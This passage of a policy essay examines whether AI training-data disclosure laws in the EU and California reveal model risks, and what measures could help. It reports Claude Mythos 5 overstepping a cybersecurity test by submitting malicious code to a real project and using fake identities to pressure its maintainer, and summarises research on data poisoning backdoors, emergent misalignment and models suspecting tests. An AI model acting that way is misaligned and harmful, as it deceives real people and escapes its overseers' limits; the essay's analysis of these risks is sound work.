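The most direct way to check a developer's account of its training would be to repeat the training. Banaei and colleagues could afford to do this for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2's training, but not for the 4 trillion tokens before that. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and few outsiders could afford to repeat that even if OpenAI gave them the data.

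Cryptography could in principle make it possible to check a disclosure without repeating the training. Before training, the developer would publish a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the whole dataset that changes if anyone alters a single character. Afterward, it would publish a mathematical proof that every training step used only data matching the fingerprint. A checker could verify the proof without seeing the data. The developer could instead train the model inside sealed hardware that certifies which program ran on which data.

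Unlike the other methods, a commitment deals directly with omissions, because a secret extra dataset would not match the fingerprint. However, Shen and colleagues treat both approaches as research directions. They say the cryptography needs to become more efficient and engineers still have to adapt sealed hardware to modern training. Security is also unsettled. Fang and colleagues titled their 2023 analysis of one scheme *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*.

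Even a perfect proof would not show that the developer had permission to use the data. An author could not use the fingerprint to look for a book, because a copy that differed by one comma would have a completely different fingerprint. If another AI model had generated part of the data, the proof would not show what that model was trained on.

### What outsiders and inspectors could check

Shen and colleagues think California's entries are mostly too general to verify from the model alone. The table applies the methods above to the main entries in both laws. Inside access means access to the developer's data, code and contracts. In Europe, the AI Office can demand some of these.

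| Entry | Law | From outside | With inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named public datasets | EU | Partly, by testing the whole collection | Yes |
| Crawlers and their treatment of opt-outs | EU | Partly, from website owners' visitor logs | Yes |
| AI models used to generate data | EU | Only if their output carries a marker | Mostly |
| Whether data includes copyrighted or personal material | California | One proven example can refute a "no" | Mostly |
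| Amount of data and collection dates | Both | No | Yes, if records exist |
| Most-copied domains | EU | No | Yes |
| Licences and purchases | Both | Only if a data owner complains | Mostly |
| Use of customers' data | EU | Rarely | Yes |
| Cleaning and removal of illegal content | Both | Rarely | Yes, from code and logs |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | California | No | Not fully |
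| That the list of sources is complete | Both | No | Not with certainty |

Inspectors with inside access are least able to check whether a disclosure is complete, because they see only what the developer kept and chose to show them. A developer could delete a pirated library after training and hand over the rest of the training data. Without a commitment made before training, inspectors would have to rely on leftover records or on employees and data suppliers who knew about the library.

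Hedged wording can also make an entry impossible to check. Even inspectors with access to every file could not disprove a statement that the data "may include" personal information.

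## Whether the required information shows how risky a model is

If every developer published a truthful summary and an inspector confirmed it, readers would know roughly where the data came from and how much there was. Whether that helps depends on what they want to find out. A publisher looking for its own articles needs different facts from a regulator worried about weapons, and some questions about a model can't be answered from its data.

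### Descriptions of data and access to it

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the outsider receives:

1. Dataset information covers what the data contains and how the developer processed it, such as its size, its sources and whether it includes personal information.
2. Supply chain information covers how the developer got the data, including licences, vendors, and the pay of the people who labelled it.
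3. Membership access lets someone submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data.
4. Subset access lets outsiders examine part of the data, such as a random sample.
5. Full access lets them examine all of it.

Dataset and supply chain information are only descriptions, and both laws stop there. Membership, subset and full access let outsiders use the data itself.

The answer to a membership query depends on what counts as the same document. Searching for exact wording would miss near-copies and paraphrases, while accepting any overlap would return a match for any document that quoted a famous speech. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers could track their data by paragraph or by phrase, which would give more useful answers but require more computing power.

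A random sample can reveal a lot about common features of a dataset. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the documents are in Polish, expects about 5%, and wants to be within one percentage point of the truth 95% of the time. If *p* is the expected share and *e* the acceptable error, the number of documents the auditor needs is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*² = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

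The answer is almost the same whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion. But a sample this small is nearly useless for finding rare items. If one document in a million were illegal, the sample would have about a 1 in 550 chance of containing any.

### The least disclosure that would serve each aim

For each aim, the table lists the minimum disclosure that Shen and colleagues matched to it, alongside what the EU and California require, assuming that developers answer truthfully.

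| Aim | Least disclosure needed | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | Dataset information | Partly | Yes |
| Learn whether a model was trained on one's own details | Membership access | No | No |
| Learn whether a model was trained on one's own work | Membership access | No, though a listed domain is a strong hint | No |
| Learn whether the developer had licences | Supply chain information | Partly | Partly |
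| Learn whether the data came from varied sources | Dataset and supply chain information | Mostly | Partly |
| Judge whether the data represents a population | Subset or full access | No | No |
| Learn whether the developer kept test questions out | Dataset information | No | Only if the developer mentions it under cleaning |
| Check whether particular test questions leaked in | Membership access | No | No |
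| Choose products whose data workers got fair pay | Supply chain information | No | No |

Both laws are most useful when a general description is enough, and least useful to people with a specific claim, such as an author with one book. Membership access would help those people most, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it is costly and could expose a developer's methods. A rival could submit thousands of documents and gradually work out what the dataset contains.

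Shen and colleagues' minimum for judging whether data represents a population seems higher than some readers need, because it is meant for an auditor who wants to measure this independently. A table of patients' ages is only a description, but it could give a hospital choosing a model to read scans most of the information it needs, and neither law requires such a table.

Leaked test questions matter for risk because developers and regulators rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 300 of them leaked into the training data. A model that gets 95% of the leaked questions right and 60% of the others scores 70.5%, more than ten points above its real level. The leak would make the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but could make it look safer than it is on a test of safe behaviour.

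### Why balanced data does not guarantee a fair model

Shen and colleagues argue that representative data is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. People often assume otherwise, treating bias as a fault in the data that developers could prevent by collecting data that represents everyone.

To see why it isn't sufficient, suppose that a hospital's patients are 95% adults and 5% children. A developer trains a model on 10,000 scans in the same proportions. If the model misreads 2% of adults' scans and 20% of children's, its overall error rate is:

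0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

A training process that minimises average error gains little from improving accuracy on children's scans when there are so few of them. Including equal numbers of scans from children and adults would not guarantee fairness. If the doctors who labelled the scans missed a disease more often in children, the model would learn to make the same mistakes.

Representative data isn't necessary because a developer can compensate during training. It could give each child's scan 19 times the weight of an adult's, so that 500 children's scans would count as much as 9,500 adults'. A developer that does this by duplicating scans might report it as data processing. But it can also apply the weighting in the training algorithm, which Shen and colleagues say no transparency requirement covers. Extra weight wouldn't teach the model how a particular disease looks in a child if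 none of the 500 children had it.

A hospital could learn more by testing the model on children's scans than by reading about its training data. But knowing what the data contains would help the hospital decide which groups to test.

### What researchers found in LAION-5B

The clearest case of outsiders finding serious harm in training data involves LAION-5B. LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset in 2022 as a public list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

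In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's list of image links for child sexual abuse material. He compared images behind the links with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a Canadian child protection charity helped confirm matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million. LAION took the dataset offline that December. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links, which child protection groups had helped it identify.

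Thiel needed the whole list to find the suspected images, because a random sample of 1,825 entries would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them. A written summary would have been even less useful, since nobody could have known from "5.85 billion images from the public web" what those images included.

However, a summary could have helped after the discovery. An EU provider must name any large public dataset it used, so a regulator could have searched the summaries for LAION-5B and listed the affected models. Such a list would have been useful because withdrawing the dataset did nothing to models already trained on it.

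LAION attracted the scandal partly because its data was open to outside scrutiny. A developer that had privately copied the same web pages would probably have collected many of the same images, but no outsider could have searched its data.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Training data also affects what a model could help someone do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about hazardous biology would keep a model from learning the subject. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and every model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in its network). One model learned from unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered version, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

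They then asked the models questions about biology that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge. A more selective version of the filter, which used a small AI model to check the flagged documents, added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

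The effect of the filtering was also hard to reverse. The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods, which developers apply after the main training.

When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it could use the information almost as well as the unfiltered one, so a model that can search the web might make up for the missing knowledge. The questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

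The filtered and unfiltered models could have nearly identical EU summaries, because they had the same sources and the same amount of training. The researchers kept the amount equal by giving the filtered models extra passes over the remaining text. The EU requires providers to describe how they removed illegal content, but scientific papers on viruses are legal, so this requirement would not cover the filter. AB 2013 does better because developers must state whether they cleaned the data and why. A candid answer would reveal the filter, but a vague one about "improving safety" would not show whether it worked.

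O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the results. Later in August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by about a third. That is a weaker result than near-total ignorance, and a reader who knew only that a developer filters its data could not tell which result to expect.

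Removing harmful text from training data does not always make a model safer. In a 2025 study of small models, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that including some toxic text in pre-training made it easier to steer a model away from toxicity afterwards. If that holds for larger models, a reader who learned from a summary that a dataset contained abusive forum posts would not know whether to be more or less worried.

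### Small differences that a summary would miss

Data descriptions mostly cover the largest sources, but several experiments suggest that very small or apparently harmless parts of the data can change how a model behaves.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. They used a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish.

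With 100 documents, it did not work. With 250, it worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% of the training tokens

A few hundred pages on obscure sites would fall far below the EU template's thresholds for naming datasets and domains. Even a candid developer could not report them, because it would not know they were there.

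Inspecting a sample would not help much. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long, the largest dataset would contain about 260 million documents. An inspector who sampled a million at random would have about a 62% chance of drawing at least one of the 250, and would then have to recognise it. Ordinary tests could also miss the problem, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

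It is less clear how dangerous this is in practice. The models tested in this experiment were smaller than today's leading ones, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. But the researchers also found that the number of malicious documents mattered more than their percentage when they fine-tuned a model to respond to a trigger by complying with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

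Data can also have effects that seem unrelated to its subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked about topics other than programming, the model then gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

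The comparison group was trained on the same code, and only the request differed: the user said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear in that group. A summary would describe both datasets as several thousand synthetic coding examples.

The model's earlier training also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour resulting from fine-tuning was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would bring it out by examining the model's internal activity as it read them before fine-tuning. A complete account of the fine-tuning data would omit that part of the explanation.

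In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal, even though someone reading the lists would have found no reference to it. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting as the same model.

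This may be a smaller worry than it first seemed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended heavily on context. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standard instructions as the fine-tuning, but only to 12.9% without them. Still, Cloud's team had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's much larger models. OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there.

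Subliminal learning is an argument for one EU requirement, that providers name the models that generated their synthetic data. If traits can pass between models through harmless-looking data, knowing which model produced the data is more useful than inspecting it. With that name, a researcher would know where to look for an inherited fault, but not whether there was one.

### What a reader could have predicted about Claude Mythos 5

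In July 2026 a leading model misbehaved seriously enough for the incident to serve as a test of what data disclosure can predict. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing several models on a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

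Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that one of the models, the company's own Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. The test conditions made this behaviour more likely, because the testers had not told the model to avoid deceiving people and an error in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

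A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggested that this result was not a one-off. It tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, the next version of Mythos.

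The researchers also replayed the original incident with facts added to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 carried on in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Its answers did not reliably predict its conduct, which shows the risk of relying on any single kind of evidence.

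AI Accountability Lab lists a published EU summary that covers Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, its review of a related model, the lab wrote that Anthropic's summaries describe data mostly at a high level and name no dataset except Common Crawl. In its system card, a long report on the model and its testing, Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which would fit almost any large model.

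A much better summary would not have changed the outcome. If Anthropic had listed every dataset, website and licence, readers would presumably have found a great deal of computer code and some material on security, and might have concluded that the model could write malicious software. They would have had no reason to expect it to invent fake people and pressure a stranger, or to behave so differently from Opus 5. The lab gave the summaries for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 identical grades, although the four models' attack rates ranged from 60% to 0.3%. The grades are meant to measure the quality of the disclosure, so a buyer could not use them to find the safest model.

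Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are an even simpler example. According to Anthropic, they are the same trained model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two products pose different risks, yet a description of their training data would be the same.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause was that Anthropic trained the model with too much emphasis on completing tasks. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training process. Developers commonly train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, but neither law requires them to explain what they rewarded. The same collection of coding problems could produce a careful model or a reckless one, depending on what counted as success.

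Testing did not give a clear warning either. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card's summary, changing the model's alignment risk, the danger that it would act against its developer's intentions, from "low" to "very low". UK AISI learned of the July attack only when its security staff noticed unusual internet traffic. The low attack rates of later Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected that they were in a test of their behaviour more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

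Even so, every useful piece of evidence about this behaviour came from watching the model act.

### Which harms data disclosure can help with

Supporters can fairly reply that the EU summary should not be blamed for missing Mythos 5's conduct, because nobody designed it to replace testing. As Blankvoort and colleagues note, it is meant to help people exercise their rights, and the AI Act has separate rules on assessing the risks of the most advanced models.

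That reply works well for the EU but less well for California, where the bill's author presented information about training data as a foundation for consumers' confidence in AI. That stated purpose encourages customers to mistake a full and honest AB 2013 statement for a sign that a model will behave well.

Data disclosure has its clearest advantage over model testing where the wrong lies in how the developer got the data. However well a model behaves, testing it will not show whether the developer paid for a book or had permission to use somebody's messages. An account of the data is therefore the right kind of evidence for copyright and privacy, even if the current summaries provide too little of it.

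Disclosure can also support testing. If developers name their datasets, regulators can trace the affected models when someone later finds illegal images in one. A statement about whether the training data included test questions would help people judge whether a high score reflects ability. A precise account of filtering would give evaluators a specific claim to check about the model's dangerous knowledge, and naming the model that produced synthetic data could help them find faults inherited from it. The EU requires developers to name large public datasets and the models behind synthetic data. California's question about cleaning might lead developers to disclose filtering and test questions.

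For harmful behaviour like that of Mythos 5, the missing information concerns the training process more than the data. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the model's full reasoning and worked closely with Anthropic, but still could not say with confidence why it attacked. An account of what Anthropic rewarded during training would probably have helped them more than a complete list of the websites it copied.

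## Measures that could make disclosure reduce harm

Proposals to improve disclosure usually strengthen one of the steps by which publishing a fact leads to less harm, and how much they help depends on which step is weakest. In the earlier hypothetical example, a regulator or journalist had about a 1 in 71 chance of reducing a harm when the company's summary was vague. The table starts from that case and changes one number at a time.

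| Change | Chance that the harm falls |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 71 |
| The reader always finds the summary | 1 in 63 |
| The company always responds to pressure | 1 in 35 |
| The company usually states the relevant fact clearly | 1 in 9 |

Given these numbers, publishing vague summaries on a better website would do very little to reduce harm. Clearer facts help most, and several of the measures below provide them without requiring the company to publish anything.

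### Better public documents

A public register would help people find summaries. Shen and colleagues recommend a single website where every company files its disclosures. The EU has a common format but no such website. A register could also show which models lack a summary. It would cost little, and developers would have few good reasons to object.

Changing the disclosure form would do more, because it would change what companies state. The form could offer only "yes", "no" or "not known", followed by space for an explanation, so that developers could not answer "may include". It could also include fields for the dates of the first and last crawl of each large website. A publisher that opted out of AI training in March 2025 could then see whether a developer was still copying its pages in April.

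ODI, a British nonprofit that works on data policy, urged the UK government in 2024 to develop mandatory reporting standards so that regulators could compare models. It wanted companies to describe both their pre-training and fine-tuning data, because those that published anything tended to cover only fine-tuning. If the reports were also structured files, a publisher could search all developers' lists at once for its own domains.

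The evidence that better disclosure documents could reduce harm is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI disclosed more on the EU's fixed form than it did in California, where there was no such form, and mines became safer after their safety records appeared in reports that investors already read. Independent grades could help non-experts, and AI Accountability Lab already publishes some. However, a developer could get a top grade for describing its training data candidly even if the data came from a pirated library.

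Regulators could ease developers' worry about revealing valuable sources by requiring public names only for the largest sites and collecting the rest confidentially.

### Confidential access for regulators

A regulator with the power to demand information does not have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence.

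Suppose that a developer's summary says its data "may include" books, and the AI Office suspects that it downloaded them from a pirate site. The office could proceed as follows:

1. **Ask for records.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask for a list of book collections, with dates and invoices. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.
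2. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Require changes.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the provider withdraw it from the market.

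Article 92 does not mention training data, so a developer might refuse to let inspectors search the dataset. The Commission could argue that a search falls under "any additional information" in Article 91, but nobody has tested this in court.

The closest precedent Christoph cites is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over the largest platforms, and Christoph believes this made other platforms take the law more seriously. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph does not measure how much platforms changed, so the precedent shows that the Commission will investigate large companies, but not that users became safer.

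The main cost is skilled staff. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the team supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 people by 2030. Outside experts can help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a 60-member Scientific Panel, which can also prompt the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

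Confidential access also limits democratic oversight. If the office asks good questions and then does nothing, the public cannot know what it learned. Christoph warns that enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without providing useful safety information.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Regulators also need to know where to look. The AI Office has three reporting channels, but they work poorly for copyright owners. The table is based on PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

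| Channel | Who can use it | Covers a missing or false public summary | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No |
| Form for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | Yes | Yes |

The general tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and it expressly excludes the articles that contain the summary duty. A novelist who finds that a model's summary is missing can still write to the office, but has no dedicated form. A newspaper that has built a search assistant on the same model could use the second channel, but it would have to give its name, and the model's developer could get access to the file when defending itself. A company that depends on the developer's model may not want to risk this.

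Opening the second channel to copyright owners would be an easy improvement. The AI Office would have to sort through many weak complaints, but it could ask for evidence, such as server logs showing visits from a developer's crawler.

Whistleblowers are most useful for revealing omissions, which inspectors can easily miss. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors and shareholders among those who can report a suspected breach. The tool opened in November 2025, but the law did not protect its users from retaliation until August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

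European employment protections may not cover an engineer in San Francisco. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which would not normally include a pirated library.

### Independent audits

An auditor with inside access can check licences, collection dates and other entries that outsiders cannot verify. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the effect of this conflict of interest in a 2013 study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

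State rules required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, they made four changes:

- The experiment assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
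- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and factories reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The biggest reductions came from the worst polluters.

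Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that their incentives caused much of the problem. The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show exactly how much each one contributed. The reports went to the regulator, which could order a factory to close, so pollution fell without public disclosure.

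A simple model shows why the choice of auditor matters. Suppose that an honest auditor loses the client, while a lenient one keeps it. Let *V* be the value of the client's future business, *b* the chance that someone repeats the auditor's test, and *K* what the auditor loses if the repeat exposes a false report. Honesty pays if:

*b* × *K* > *V*

If future business (*V*) is worth $25 million and someone repeats 20% of the tests, the loss from being caught must exceed $125 million to deter misconduct. Random assignment makes *V* close to zero because the client does not choose who gets the next audit, so even a modest penalty may be enough.

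### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Six AI companies are about to hire auditors much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

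The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The table compares this promise with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw | The company |
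| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The company |
| Who checks the auditor | No routine check | Independent technicians | No stated check |
| Standard for the audit | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | Internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |

The timetable is also odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by 31 January. That would give the auditors someone to report to besides the managers whose work they examine.

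None of the five commitments Stan lists mentions training data. The internal controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, so a good audit might catch behaviour like that of Claude Mythos 5. But a publisher could not use that audit to find out whether a training data summary was true.

The White House could adapt Gujarat's approach by having the companies pay into a common fund, assigning approved auditors at random and asking a government laboratory to repeat some of their tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where technicians could remeasure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no comparable limits, and Christoph says qualified independent evaluators are scarce. If only three firms can do the work and two already advise the company, there is only one left to assign.

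An outside body could also certify a dataset by inspecting it and publishing only a verdict, which could keep the sources secret. But Matulionyte argues in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that certification, like publishing datasets or summaries, faces problems of cost and effectiveness. Certifiers can also set their standards too low, as TRUSTe did with its privacy seals, which went disproportionately to untrustworthy websites.

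### Access for researchers

Researchers given access to training data could look for problems that a regulator has not thought of. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act provides a model for such access. It lets approved researchers study unpublished data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher applies to a national authority and has to show independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and explain how the data will stay secure. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, or platforms' measures against them, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge. The platform can ask the authority to amend the request if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

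The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to examine training data. With such a right, they could search a private dataset for known abuse images, as David Thiel did with LAION's public list. They could also measure how well the data represents different groups, which a written summary cannot show. To protect the data, a developer could run the researchers' code on its own computers and release only the results, after a check.

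There is little evidence yet of how well Article 40's access to internal data works. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the DSA covers under a separate, simpler procedure. The fine suggests that researchers will need a regulator's support even when the law entitles them to data. Developers would have to pay for secure facilities and staff, and researchers might wait months for approval.

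### Membership queries for copyright owners

A novelist has a narrower question than a researcher. A membership query would answer it directly, but no current law makes developers answer one.

Searching training data for exact text looks technically manageable. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a passage from the output of its OLMo model and finds matching text in trillions of tokens of training data within seconds. Searching for paraphrases would take more computation.

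Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that authors can benefit financially from knowing whether their books are in a developer's data. Authors could search a list of the pirated books that the settlement covered, and the payment came to about $3,000 per book. The list led to payment because a judge had already refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books as fair use. If a developer had trained only on books it had bought, an author might have learned that their book was in the data but received nothing.

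A neutral body could keep rivals from using the queries to map a dataset by running the searches itself, requiring proof of ownership and limiting how many documents each person submits. A "no" would still be only as reliable as the search and the records, and could falsely reassure an author whose book the developer had used and then deleted.

### Subpoenas and presumptions of use

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give copyright owners a way to get records without first filing a full lawsuit. Senator Peter Welch introduced it in 2024 and again in July 2025 with support from both parties. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

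The bill would let copyright owners ask a court clerk for a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on their work. They would have to swear that they wanted the records only to protect their rights, and they would have to keep them confidential. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

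The presumption matters because it changes what a developer gains from silence. In the earlier calculation, a developer stayed vague if the expected fine, *q* × *F*, was smaller than the expected copyright loss from candour, *d* × *L*. Let *u* be how much a presumption raises the silent developer's chance of losing a copyright case, which would cost it *L*. The developer now stays vague only if:

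*q* × *F* + *u* × *L* < *d* × *L*

Suppose a developer that stays silent has a 1% chance of a €600 million fine, the copyright case against it is worth €1.5 billion, and being candid raises its chance of losing that case by 10 percentage points. Without a presumption, the expected cost is €6 million for silence and €150 million for candour. If the presumption raises a silent developer's chance of losing by 15 points, the expected cost of silence rises to €231 million. The developer then does better to be candid, without the regulator having to impose more fines.

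French senators proposed a similar rule in December 2025, under which courts would presume use once some evidence made it plausible. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a presumption of use when a developer fails to meet its transparency duties. The AI Act still contains no such presumption.

A presumption can also be unfair, because a developer that never used a novel may be unable to prove it, particularly if it has lost some of its records. Even with the presumption, an American author would have to defeat a fair use defence.

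### Rules on what companies may do

Lawmakers can also limit the harmful practice itself. The most useful comparison of a limit with a disclosure comes from the US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009, which limited several fees, including late fees. It also made banks print on monthly statements how much interest customers would save by paying off their balance in 36 months instead of making only minimum payments.

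In a 2015 study, Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues examined records from 160 million card accounts. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the Act did not cover, to separate the Act's effects from those of the financial crisis.

| | Fee limits | Disclosure on statements |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Borrowing costs fell by 1.6% of average balances a year | Slightly more customers paid the 36-month amount |
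| Wider effect | Consumers saved about $11.9 billion a year | No detectable change in overall payments |

Borrowers with poor credit scores gained the most from the fee limits. The researchers found no sign that banks made up for the lost fees by raising interest or lending less.

This strongly supports fee limits, but the two measures addressed somewhat different problems. The limits reduced what banks charged, while the disclosure was meant to change how quickly customers repaid. A fee is also much easier to define than an acceptable dataset.

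China has tried to define a safety standard for training data. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Developers must sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Under the 2024 requirements, they must also inspect at least 4,000 random items from the finished dataset by hand, and at least 96% must pass.

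A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to estimate how common a problem is, but under a percentage limit, a dataset of a billion pages could pass with 40 million unacceptable ones. If abuse images were as rare as the suspected ones in LAION-5B, the sample would have only about a 1 in 450 chance of including any. A duty to compare every image with databases of known abuse images would be more useful for finding them.

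The standards also show the political danger of regulating content. China's list of unacceptable material includes calls to overthrow the state and content that harms the country's image, so developers must remove political speech as well as material that most countries ban. No study comparable to the credit card research shows how much harm the standards have prevented.

Democratic governments could choose narrower rules, such as a ban on training with private messages unless users agree. To limit dangerous capabilities, they could require developers of the most advanced models to filter certain hazardous biology out of their training data, an approach that worked well in experiments on small models. Regulators would still need access to records to enforce either rule, but consumers would not have to read anything.

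### Testing models and reporting incidents

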